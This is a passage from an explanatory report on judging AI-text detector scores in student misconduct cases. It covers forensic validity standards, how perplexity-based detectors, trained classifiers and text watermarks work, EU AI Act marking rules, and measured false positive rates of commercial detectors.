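- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it.

The 1999 *Kumho Tire* ruling extended this approach to experts who are not scientists. The factors are guidance rather than a checklist, and Selznick finds that courts have only sometimes applied them to authorship experts.

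The error rate deserves the most attention because a method can have a manual, a literature and many satisfied users and still be wrong half the time. In *Who Wrote This?: Modern Forensic Authorship Analysis as a Model for Valid Forensic Science*, Ainsworth and Juola (2019) argue that validity testing and measured error rates are the best guarantees of reliability, and that authorship analysis can be a model for other forensic sciences in this respect. They cite the PAN competitions, whose organisers keep the true authors secret from the teams.

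Juola reports in *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution* that the 2015 competition set 1,265 problems, using documents that averaged 641 words. The best program on English texts had an AUC of 0.811, which means it would rate a true match above a false one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Juola adds that combining tests can reduce errors. If three tests each have a 30% error rate and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time. Tests run on the same text may not be independent, because an unusual topic could cause errors in all of them.

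### Three changes in forensic science

DNA profiling, which investigators first used in the late 1980s, made other forensic evidence look weak by comparison. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a specific person with high certainty. Grant describes three resulting changes and asks how far authorship analysis has adopted them.

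One change was to control contextual bias, the effect of background information on an expert's judgement. In 2004 a police officer telephoned Grant to say a "high-value terrorist" would go free in 40 hours unless someone could prove the man had written a certain document. Grant agreed to help, and now thinks he had compromised the analysis before it began. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged in real cases, along with a story suggesting the opposite answer. The examiners contradicted their earlier judgement in two-thirds of cases.

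Grant's remedy is to divide the work between a case manager and a case analyst. The manager deals with the police or lawyers and chooses the texts. The analyst, who ideally does not know which side is paying, studies the known writings and fixes a list of features that distinguish the candidates before seeing the disputed text. The separation can't be complete, because a text such as a threatening letter reveals much of the story itself.

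Forensic scientists also now expect validation, which means measuring how often a method is right when the answer is known. In 2016, a panel of US presidential advisers said that a method for comparing samples needs a consistent procedure and a measured false positive rate and sensitivity. These rates depend on the material as well as the method, as van Halteren's benchmark showed. Grant cites a voice comparison system that performed much worse under conditions like those of the case than in the tests reported to the court.

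Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, calls for tests on the short, messy and unedited writing found in real cases. In one case, an FBI agent treated the spelling "don;t" as a unique mark of the writer. Chaski points out that it appeared only in the typed documents, where the writer had failed to press the shift key, and not in the handwritten ones. Anyone comparing typed and handwritten texts could have mistaken this typing error for evidence that different people wrote them.

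Russia hired Chaski to analyse a $50 billion arbitration award to former owners of the oil company Yukos, and she concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the award's sections. Grant, who had criticised her analysis in a report for the case, recounts that a Dutch appeal court called it problematic in 2020 because it assumed that each section had a single author. Tests on single-author texts could not establish an error rate for a document that several people had drafted.

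The remaining change is in how experts report results. Traditionally, an expert declared a match or no match, which came close to deciding the case. Under the newer approach, the expert gives a likelihood ratio that compares the suspect with other possible authors, and the court combines it with the other evidence. Suppose a disputed email has a spelling that appears in 90% of the suspect's emails. Under the traditional approach, the expert would have declared a match however common the spelling was among other people. The likelihood ratio takes this into account. It is only 1.5 if 60% of other people's emails have the spelling, but 30 if 3% do.

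### Objections to the new standards

Suitable validation data are scarce. A laboratory can reuse validation tests for fingerprint methods in many cases, but authorship cases differ in genre, length and period, and many programs choose a new set of features each time. Grant suggests validating whole procedures for common types of case, then using known texts from each case to check that the features distinguish its candidate authors. He thinks PAN does not yet meet the need for validation data, because its texts are unlike forensic ones and its scoring rewards correct classification rather than a good estimate of the weight of evidence. Cammarota and colleagues also found that stylometry largely lacks a coherent way to calculate that weight.

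A likelihood ratio also depends on who else might have written the text. In the appeal over Derek Bentley's murder conviction, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard showed that "I then", a phrase in Bentley's supposed confession, was typical of police statements, whereas ordinary speakers usually said "then I". The phrase helps to distinguish Bentley from a police officer but does little to distinguish one officer from another. In many cases, nobody can say which group of possible authors to use for the comparison.

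People also misread likelihood ratios. Studies cited by Grant found that judges and forensic scientists understood them poorly, and that mock jurors sometimes took weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. This is a reason to explain the figures carefully rather than report only a "match", which hides the same uncertainty and gives listeners no way to judge it.

### Measuring a detector's score against these requirements

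Universities do not have to apply Daubert, but its requirements are still a good way to judge how much weight to give a detector's score. Later sections cover what courts and ombudsmen expect of universities in student cases.

Commercial detectors do best on testing. Independent teams have tried them on texts of known origin, and the best-tested products have much stronger support than cusum had in 1991. But the results may not carry over to a new version. Saha and colleagues tested Pangram 3.0, so a teacher who now uses version 3.1 cannot assume that the figures still apply. Peer review has the same limit, since it covers the published study and not necessarily the product in use.

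Standards for using the scores are less developed. Turnitin tells instructors not to rely on its report alone, but that advice does not specify who may run a check, on which essays, or what happens when two detectors disagree. Specialists also do not generally accept a score as proof. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review mainly of research from 2023 to 2025, concludes that false positives for non-native English writers and the ease of evading detectors raise doubts under Daubert. It calls for tests of error and bias across groups of writers. The review's evidence is older than the newest detectors, so those tests need to cover current versions.

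The program has no information about the student, which is an advantage in avoiding contextual bias. The instructor does know the student, and may have run the check because of an existing suspicion. Seeing "98%" before rereading the essay could also influence the instructor, much as the stories influenced Dror's fingerprint examiners. Writing down any concerns about the essay before opening the report would reduce that risk.

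To validate the detector for the biology essay, a university would need biology essays by similar students, including some who write in a second language and some who use permitted editing tools. The university could run the detector on work submitted for the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and count how many pieces it flags. To measure sensitivity, the university would also need AI-written and AI-edited answers to the same questions.

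To turn the score into a likelihood ratio, the university would have to know how often AI-written essays receive a score like this one, and how often essays that broke no rule do. An expert following Grant's approach would report that ratio and leave the verdict to the panel.

The expert would also have to explain the result. In a 2013 dispute over a will, an English judge dismissed evidence from a heavily computational analysis. Grant thinks this was partly because the analyst could not explain how the analysis had reached its conclusion. He argues that even a well-validated program is not enough if nobody can examine how it reached its result in the particular case. A student who receives only a percentage has the same difficulty, because the percentage doesn't identify anything in the essay that the student could explain or dispute.

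## How do detectors and watermarks identify machine text?

A detector's score of 98% could come from several different calculations. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others learn from labelled examples to distinguish human writing from machine writing. A watermark detector tests for a pattern that the model's provider deliberately put into the text, regardless of its style. These methods make different kinds of mistakes, so an accused student needs to know which one produced the score.

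### Scores from a model's own probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. A detector can run an essay through a model and record the probability of each token the writer actually used. Perplexity summarises those probabilities. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

log perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

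Here L is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a token, given the tokens before it.

Suppose an essay continues "Plants use sunlight to" with "make sugar from water", and the model gives those four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. If the last word is instead "scratch", with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 6.3.

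Text from language models consists mostly of words that such models rate as probable, so early detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But people also write predictable prose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to an editing company from 2018 to 2022. The four that used simple token statistics flagged nearly all of the manuscripts.

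Perplexity can also make machine text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The request makes "capybara" and "black holes" likely words, but a detector scores the answer without the request, so the combination looks unlikely. The passage's perplexity, measured with Falcon, was higher than the average for either human or machine text.

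Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the text's perplexity with a baseline. It takes two closely related models and calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text. To do so, it multiplies the first model's probability for every token v in the vocabulary by the logarithm of the second model's probability, adds up the products, and averages over the text:

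log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)

Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The denominator is a baseline that estimates how surprising the next word would be if a similar machine were choosing it. In a story about a capybara with a telescope, almost anything could come next, so the baseline rises along with the perplexity. The story scored 0.73, meaning its words were only 73% as surprising as the baseline. Binoculars correctly classed it as machine text because the score was well below the threshold of 0.901. A person's plain laboratory report might have a lower perplexity than the story and still score near 1, about the average for human writing, because its baseline is also low.

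Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. But it only partly corrects perplexity's weakness, because its score still reflects what a language model would be likely to write, which includes human writing the model has memorised. Hans and colleagues found that the US Constitution scored 0.76, and that three of the 11 famous texts they tested fell on the machine side of the threshold. In languages that Falcon had seen little of, such as Urdu, the errors were mostly in the other direction, with Binoculars often classing machine text as human.

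"Binoculars" is a method that can produce different detectors, depending on the pair of models it runs on and the threshold the user chooses. *SPADE* (2026) ran it with three pairs of models, and each pair gives its own scores. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that users choose the threshold to achieve a desired false positive rate.

Fast-DetectGPT measures whether the words in a text are more probable than the alternatives a model would have generated in their place. Like Binoculars, it needs only a language model's probabilities and no labelled training texts, but it flagged about a quarter of the manuscripts on which Binoculars made almost no errors.

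### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier starts with a large collection of texts labelled "human" or "AI". Typically, an existing language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the weight given to each number until the classifier makes as few mistakes as possible on the collection. For a new essay, the classifier adds up the weighted numbers to get a total, t, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

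score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3.9 gives 98%. The formula turns any total into something that looks like a probability. Whether 98% of essays with that score really are AI-written depends on all the essays tested, including how many of them are AI-written.

The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human examples from the AI examples, which may not be what its developers intended. If the human examples were mostly casual web posts and the AI examples mostly tidy essays, tidiness would count as evidence of AI. In Park and colleagues' study, three publicly available classifiers flagged between 17% and 93% of the same human manuscripts. Human editing lowered the rate for two of them and slightly raised it for the third, so they had evidently learned different cues.

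Developers can reduce a detector's false positives by retraining it on human texts that it wrongly flagged. They run a first version on a large body of writing that is certainly human, such as reviews posted before 2022. If it wrongly flags 1% of a million reviews, they have 10,000 hard examples. For each one, they have a language model write a review on the same subject and of about the same length, then add both sets to the training data and retrain the detector. Because the reviews in each pair match in subject and approximate length, the detector has to use other features to separate them. Training on the other 990,000 reviews would have improved it little, since it already classified them correctly. Pangram's founders described a procedure of this kind in 2024, under the name "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors".

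Retraining a classifier on human text that it wrongly flagged as machine-written reduces such errors only for the kinds of writing in the developers' collection. A classifier retrained on restaurant reviews may still wrongly flag laboratory reports. Retraining can also make the classifier miss more machine text that resembles the human examples, so developers need to remeasure both its sensitivity and its false positive rate.

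Many classifiers now have a "mixed" label. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* describes GPTZero in 2024 as reporting three probabilities: that a text was entirely AI-written, entirely human-written, or a combination. Suppose an essay gets 40% for AI, 45% for mixed and 15% for human. The most likely label is "mixed", but the classifier gives an 85% probability that AI wrote at least part of the essay, which is more than twice the "entirely AI" figure.

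Other tools score each passage of a document separately and label the document mixed if only some passages look like AI writing. A document written entirely by a person can also get this label by chance. If each of ten passages had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. An instructor can't tell from either kind of "mixed" label whether a model drafted a paragraph or corrected its grammar, unless the developer trained the classifier to separate the two.

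### Classifiers that name the model

A classifier can also identify which model likely wrote a text. It calculates a score for each candidate model and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the scores for models A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

Totals of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Even if the text fit all three models badly, perhaps because a fourth model wrote it, the classifier would still report a 67% probability for A. This is the closed-set problem again, and it limits what we can conclude from high accuracy. The classifier mentioned earlier correctly identified which of five chat systems wrote a text 97.1% of the time. If a sixth system had written a fifth of the texts, the classifier would have got all of those wrong, and its overall accuracy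 would have been about 78%.

Developers can allow for unlisted models by rejecting low totals, or by training the classifier on text from many other models under the label "other". These methods work best when the unlisted model's writing differs from that of the candidates. They wouldn't help much with a model like Kimi K3, whose text other models usually attributed to Claude.

### The limit on any detector

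Better training can bring a detector closer to the best possible performance, but sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to identify its source. Schnell derives the limit by imagining an essay that is equally likely to be drawn from human writing or AI writing, and a detector that has the exact probability of each source producing any possible essay.

Suppose there are only three kinds of essay:

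| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Idiosyncratic | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The best rule is to attribute each essay to the source more likely to produce that kind of essay. It attributes formulaic essays to AI and idiosyncratic ones to humans, and for ordinary essays either choice works equally well. The rule is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the essay, so its errors in each row are the smaller of the two shares. These smaller shares add up to 70%, and since each source supplies half the essays, the average error is half of that, or 35%.

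The same reasoning works for any number of possible essays. If P_H(x) and P_A(x) are the probabilities of essay x under the human and AI lotteries, then

least average error = ½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1. So the sum of the smaller probabilities is 1 minus half the sum of all the gaps. That half-sum is the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if the two lotteries are identical and 1 if they have no essay in common:

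least average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

In the table, the gaps are 30%, 0% and 30%, so TV is 30% and the formula again gives 35%. At any threshold, sensitivity can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. For example, a detector that flags every formulaic essay catches 50% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. That 30-point gap is the largest any detector could achieve here.

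Two papers from 2023 have compatible results, although they seem to draw opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Schnell explains that Sadasivan and colleagues related the performance of the best possible detector to total variation, and showed experimentally that paraphrasing can make machine text much harder to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated how much more text a detector needs if some difference between the distributions remains. Rewriting can bring the distributions closer together, which lowers the limit on detection for a text of a given length, but a longer text gives the detector more evidence of any remaining difference.

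In the example, judging from a single essay gives a 35% error rate. If we had 25 essays produced independently by the same source, counting the formulaic and idiosyncratic ones would reduce the error rate to about 3%. If both possible sources produced the two kinds of essay in the same proportions, the error rate would stay at 50% however many essays we had.

The independence assumption is a problem in real cases because people do not draw a new style at random for each essay. A student who writes formulaically will probably do so in all 25 essays, so testing more of that student's work would increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer. Schnell similarly points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist writing in a second language differ greatly, and that models and prompts vary too. Nobody can therefore calculate one value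 of TV that applies to every case. The success of current detectors shows only that the two distributions were far enough apart for the texts tested.

### The arithmetic of a watermark

A watermark avoids this limit by giving the detector information beyond the text's style. The detector has the secret key that the provider used in selecting the model's words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known simple watermark in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Someone without the key can't tell which tokens were green, but the detector can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in the text.

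Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list and T the number of tokens checked. In text written without the key, each token has a probability γ of being green. If the tokens are independent, the expected number of green tokens is γT and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score works as it did in Burrows's Delta, with G as the actual number of green tokens:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

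Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage has 130 green tokens. The expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the z-score is about 4.2. Under the normal approximation, unmarked text would score at least that high about once in 90,000 passages. A 100-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens would have a z-score of 3 and a false alarm probability of about 1 in 740, which is why short texts are poor evidence.

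Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, does not favour a fixed half of the vocabulary. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that Claude's watermark is a version of this method, and that the idea of changing only the source of the randomness goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

SynthID-Text chooses words through a kind of knockout tournament. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%. The program draws two candidates using those probabilities, and the key and the preceding words give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Both candidates will be "overcast" 49% of the time, and one will be "overcast" and the other "grey" 42% of the time. Each word should win half of these mixed pairs over many different contexts, so "overcast"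 is still chosen 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* likewise says that a word with a 70% chance is still chosen about 70% of the time.

The detector can nevertheless find a pattern. The winner has a score of 1 half the time when the two candidates are the same word, and three-quarters of the time when they differ, because only one of them needs a score of 1. Overall, the winner has a score of 1 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The full method runs several rounds for each token, which provides more evidence. If the model is certain of the next word, as in Anthropic's example of "Mathematica" after "Principia", every candidate is the same and the watermark adds nothing. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark.

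### Checking the false alarm rate

The figure of 1 in 90,000 holds only if every token provides independent evidence, but real text repeats itself. In the green-list scheme, the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. Suppose the 200-token passage is a legal form made up of 50 different pairs that each occur four times. The expected number of green tokens is still 100, but there are only 50 independent results, each counted four times. The standard deviation doubles to about 14, the z-score for 130 green tokens falls to 2.1, and the false alarm probability rises to about 1 in 60.

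Counting each pair only once would solve that problem, but common phrases cause another. If a fixed key happens to colour many of the stock phrases of laboratory reports green, every student who writes one will start with a raised score. Human writers also quote and copy, so an essay may contain watermarked text even though its author never used the model. The provider therefore needs to run the detector on many kinds of human writing, in large amounts, and count the false alarms. Even a true rate of 1 in 90,000 would produce about 11 false alarms in a million human texts.

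Outsiders can't easily make these checks because only someone with the key can run the detector. According to Every, Anthropic has not published Claude's exact scoring thresholds.

Anthropic says that even a correct detection of its watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect. If it translates a student's essay, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark even though the ideas and argument are the student's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications teams whose own press releases could carry an AI signature after Claude tidies or translates them.

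### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

A text may have no detectable watermark because a person wrote it, it is too short, or someone rewrote a model's output. It may also come from a model that has no watermark or uses a different key. Claude's detector can't find Gemini's watermark, for example. Coverage was uneven when the EU's rules took effect in August 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that Google was marking text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI's page listed images and audio but not text. Anthropic was marking text only from models launched since 2 August and was still working on the older ones.

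Suppose that, because of these gaps, a university's checks find a watermark in 30% of AI-written essays and almost no human-written ones. The checks would then find no watermark in 70% of AI-written essays and nearly 100% of human-written ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI wrote an essay would still put the chance at about 41% after a clean result. A clean result therefore doesn't clear a student, and it doesn't suggest that the student removed a watermark.

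### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

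The provider must add watermarks, so a student who hands in unmarked text has not broken this rule. Organisations and professionals who publish on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label some AI-written text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this second duty does not cover personal use, or text that has had proper human review or editorial control.

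Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, text combining human and AI material still needs a mark. The guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words and captions, and messages sent only between machines. The AI Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. A university therefore can't assume that permitted grammar help will leave a mark, or that it won't.

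The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. In *The Watermarking Era*, Uuk (2026) puts this at roughly 150 words and reports that the drafters agreed the threshold after discussions with major providers.

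The Code also requires signatories to test their detectors on their own systems' output and on other content, and to show low error rates, but it sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may use internal ones. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal that shows which detector to use.

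Providers must normally offer their detectors to anyone who might see the output. For watermarks in free-form text, however, the Code lets them limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results may be misleading. The Code lists educational organisations, regulators and the media among these users, but not individual students or writers. Anthropic has opened its detector to similar organisations. An accused student may therefore have to rely on the university to run the check.

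On request, the provider must supply a digitally signed result that identifies the detector, the time of the check and the exact text. The result identifies the text by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. The student could use this to confirm that the university tested the right version of the essay, but the result need not include an error rate.

The Code treats the detection of unmarked text, which most universities have used until now, as optional. When its drafters finished in June 2026, they did not consider such methods mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

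## How often is human writing flagged, and whose?

To measure a detector's false positive rate, a tester needs texts that people certainly wrote. Testers usually choose texts from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because few people had written with a language model by then. They run the detector on a large collection of these essays, reviews or articles and count every flag as an error.

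### The trouble with old texts

This method measures errors on older writing, which may not represent how students write now. Since 2022, students have gained grammar tools that rewrite whole sentences. They also read a good deal of AI-generated text, and some may have picked up its habits. Developers may also have trained detectors on public collections of old writing, and a detector will probably make fewer mistakes on texts it was trained on.

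In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that detectors flagged recent abstracts much more often than older ones. They ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Some of the recent authors had presumably used a model, but others may have written unaided in a style that the detectors mistake for a machine's. Nobody knows how each author worked, so we can't say how many of the flags were errors.

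Among the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 26.6% of those in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Both detectors tended to give higher scores to abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary, so a theologian who wrote without AI might be more likely to be flagged than a chemist who did the same. But Karr and colleagues pooled original and AI-rewritten abstracts in that analysis. Theology's usual vocabulary also can't fully explain the difference, because neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

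### How much a clean result proves

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that the detector flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we look for the p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

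Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector flags none of 200 human texts, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is 1.5%. For the 306 old abstracts, the bound is about 1%. To support a claim of "1 in 10,000", a tester needs about 30,000 human texts with no false positives. If the detector flags one of them, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000.

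Do mentions a study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments a score of zero. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1.9%, or 19 false flags for every 1,000 honest essays.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent and resemble the ones the detector will later check. Two hundred essays by 40 students provide less evidence than 200 essays by 200 students, because a student with an unusual style may trigger the same error five times.

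### Independent tests of commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. The table shows the share of these passages that each detector flagged at three thresholds.

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
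|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| RoBERTa | 97.7% | 95.0% | 89.9% |

The RoBERTa detector is a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its scores barely distinguished human passages from the newer AI text in the test, so no threshold would have made it useful. The three commercial products did far better. Pangram flagged no human passages at a threshold of 0.5, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.15%, or about 1 in 660. But none of the passages were student essays, and half came from novels published before 2000.

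Jabarian and Imas also set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the one with the largest gap between sensitivity and false positive rate on these same passages. This method gives equal weight to false accusations and missed AI texts. For restaurant reviews, Pangram's threshold was just 0.002, with a false positive rate of 0.75%. GPTZero's highest false positive rate under this method was 2.4%, on Amazon reviews.

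They suggest that an institution should instead set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then choose a threshold that meets it. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. But with only 1,992 human-written passages, meeting that limit just means flagging none of them. The upper bound on the false positive rate is still 0.15%, so an institution could not promise its students a rate of 1 in 10,000.

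Very short texts caused more errors. On restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was 2.5% and GPTZero's was 3.3%, although the test included only 160 human passages of that length across all genres. Originality.ai did not score some of them.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied writing much closer to student coursework, from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy submitted from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated all essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written. The table gives the lowest and highest annual false positive rates in those three years for GPTZero's model 3.9 and Pangram 3.1.

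| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

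The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant submitted several essays, any of which could be falsely flagged. Counting "Mixed" as evidence of AI makes an even larger difference. In 2022, Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" for only 0.5% of applicants, but labelled at least one "AI" or "Mixed" for 11.9%. An admissions office that treated either label as proof of rule-breaking would have wrongly suspected about one applicant in eight.

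The share of applicants with an "AI" or "Mixed" label from Pangram nearly doubled from 6.3% in 2020 to 2022. A few people may have used ChatGPT on its first day, or an earlier, less familiar AI writing tool. If AI use doesn't explain the increase, human writing had become more likely to trigger Pangram's "Mixed" label before ChatGPT could have influenced it, and a rate measured on 2020 essays was already out of date by 2022.

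Isley and colleagues used only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label for their main results. Only that label and Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average (0.8% and 0.3%, respectively). GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they published the less favorable figures too.

They also found that the text around an essay can affect its label. Removing page headers, essay questions and stray formatting before the main analysis changed the labels of 1,015 essays from across the six years, or 2.7%, and 865 of those lost an "AI" label. An instructor who uploads a whole file, with its cover sheet and assignment question, may get a different result from one who pastes in only the student's words.

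People also flag human writing. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers judged essays from a set of 100, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classed it differently nearly a third of the time. If GPTZero's labels were right, the officers wrongly suspected human writers in those cases. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for measured quality and GPTZero's label. An applicant can lose marks this way without learning of the suspicion. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which AI experts detected machine text successfully, so these results may not apply to more practised readers.

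### Human writing that a model has polished

Many honest writers now use a model to improve their prose. To test how detectors treat such writing, Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the 306 old abstracts, making at least some changes to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewritten abstracts and GPTZero flagged 37.6%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. In a similar test on the recent abstracts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of rewritten abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

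These rates are much higher than those of Saha and colleagues, who found that Pangram and GPTZero labelled only about 3% of polished peer reviews "AI". But Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the reviewer's meaning and counted only the "AI" label, while Karr and colleagues required changes and counted any score of at least 0.5. Pangram's percentage covers AI-assisted as well as AI-generated text, so a heavily polished abstract could pass 0.5 without Pangram classing it as fully generated. The studies also used different models, kinds of writing and versions of Pangram.

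The instructions to Gemini covered much more than correcting grammar, so the 64.4% count as false positives only where the rules allow a model to rewrite whole passages.

Someone who tries to hide AI use may be less likely to be flagged than someone who openly uses AI to polish their writing. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a program designed to evade detection, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4% of them. A detector that fails against one such program may still succeed against another. When Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

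### What the companies claim

*All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), written by Pangram's co-founder, gives the company's own false positive rates. The overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, but it varies with the kind of writing. Emi reports 0.004% (1 in 25,000) for academic essays, 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. Pangram works best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words, in complete sentences, of a kind that is common online. Emi advises against using it on outlines, mathematics, very short answers or writing that follows a template, which could include a biology student's laboratory report.

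A company would need to test its detector on at least 75,000 human essays, with none flagged as AI, to support a false positive rate of 0.004%. Emi says that Pangram's large test sets contain between 10,000 and 10 million texts from before ChatGPT, but doesn't say how many are essays. If only 10,000 were, a test with no false positives would support a rate no lower than 0.03%.

Even a large test set can be misleading, as Pangram discovered early on. One version of its detector did very well on a large set of Wikipedia articles but badly on a smaller set that staff had collected by hand. Emi explains that the human articles in the large set had oddly formatted pronunciation guides after people's names. The detector had learned to rely on that formatting, which didn't help it classify articles from elsewhere.

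The admissions essays suggest a higher error rate than Pangram's figure for academic essays. If 0.3% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly labelled "AI", and each wrote about five, then Pangram mislabelled at least 0.06% of the essays, or about 1 in 1,700. That is still very low, but it is 15 times Pangram's figure. The difference may be due to the software version, the kind of essay or a few undetected uses of AI in 2022.

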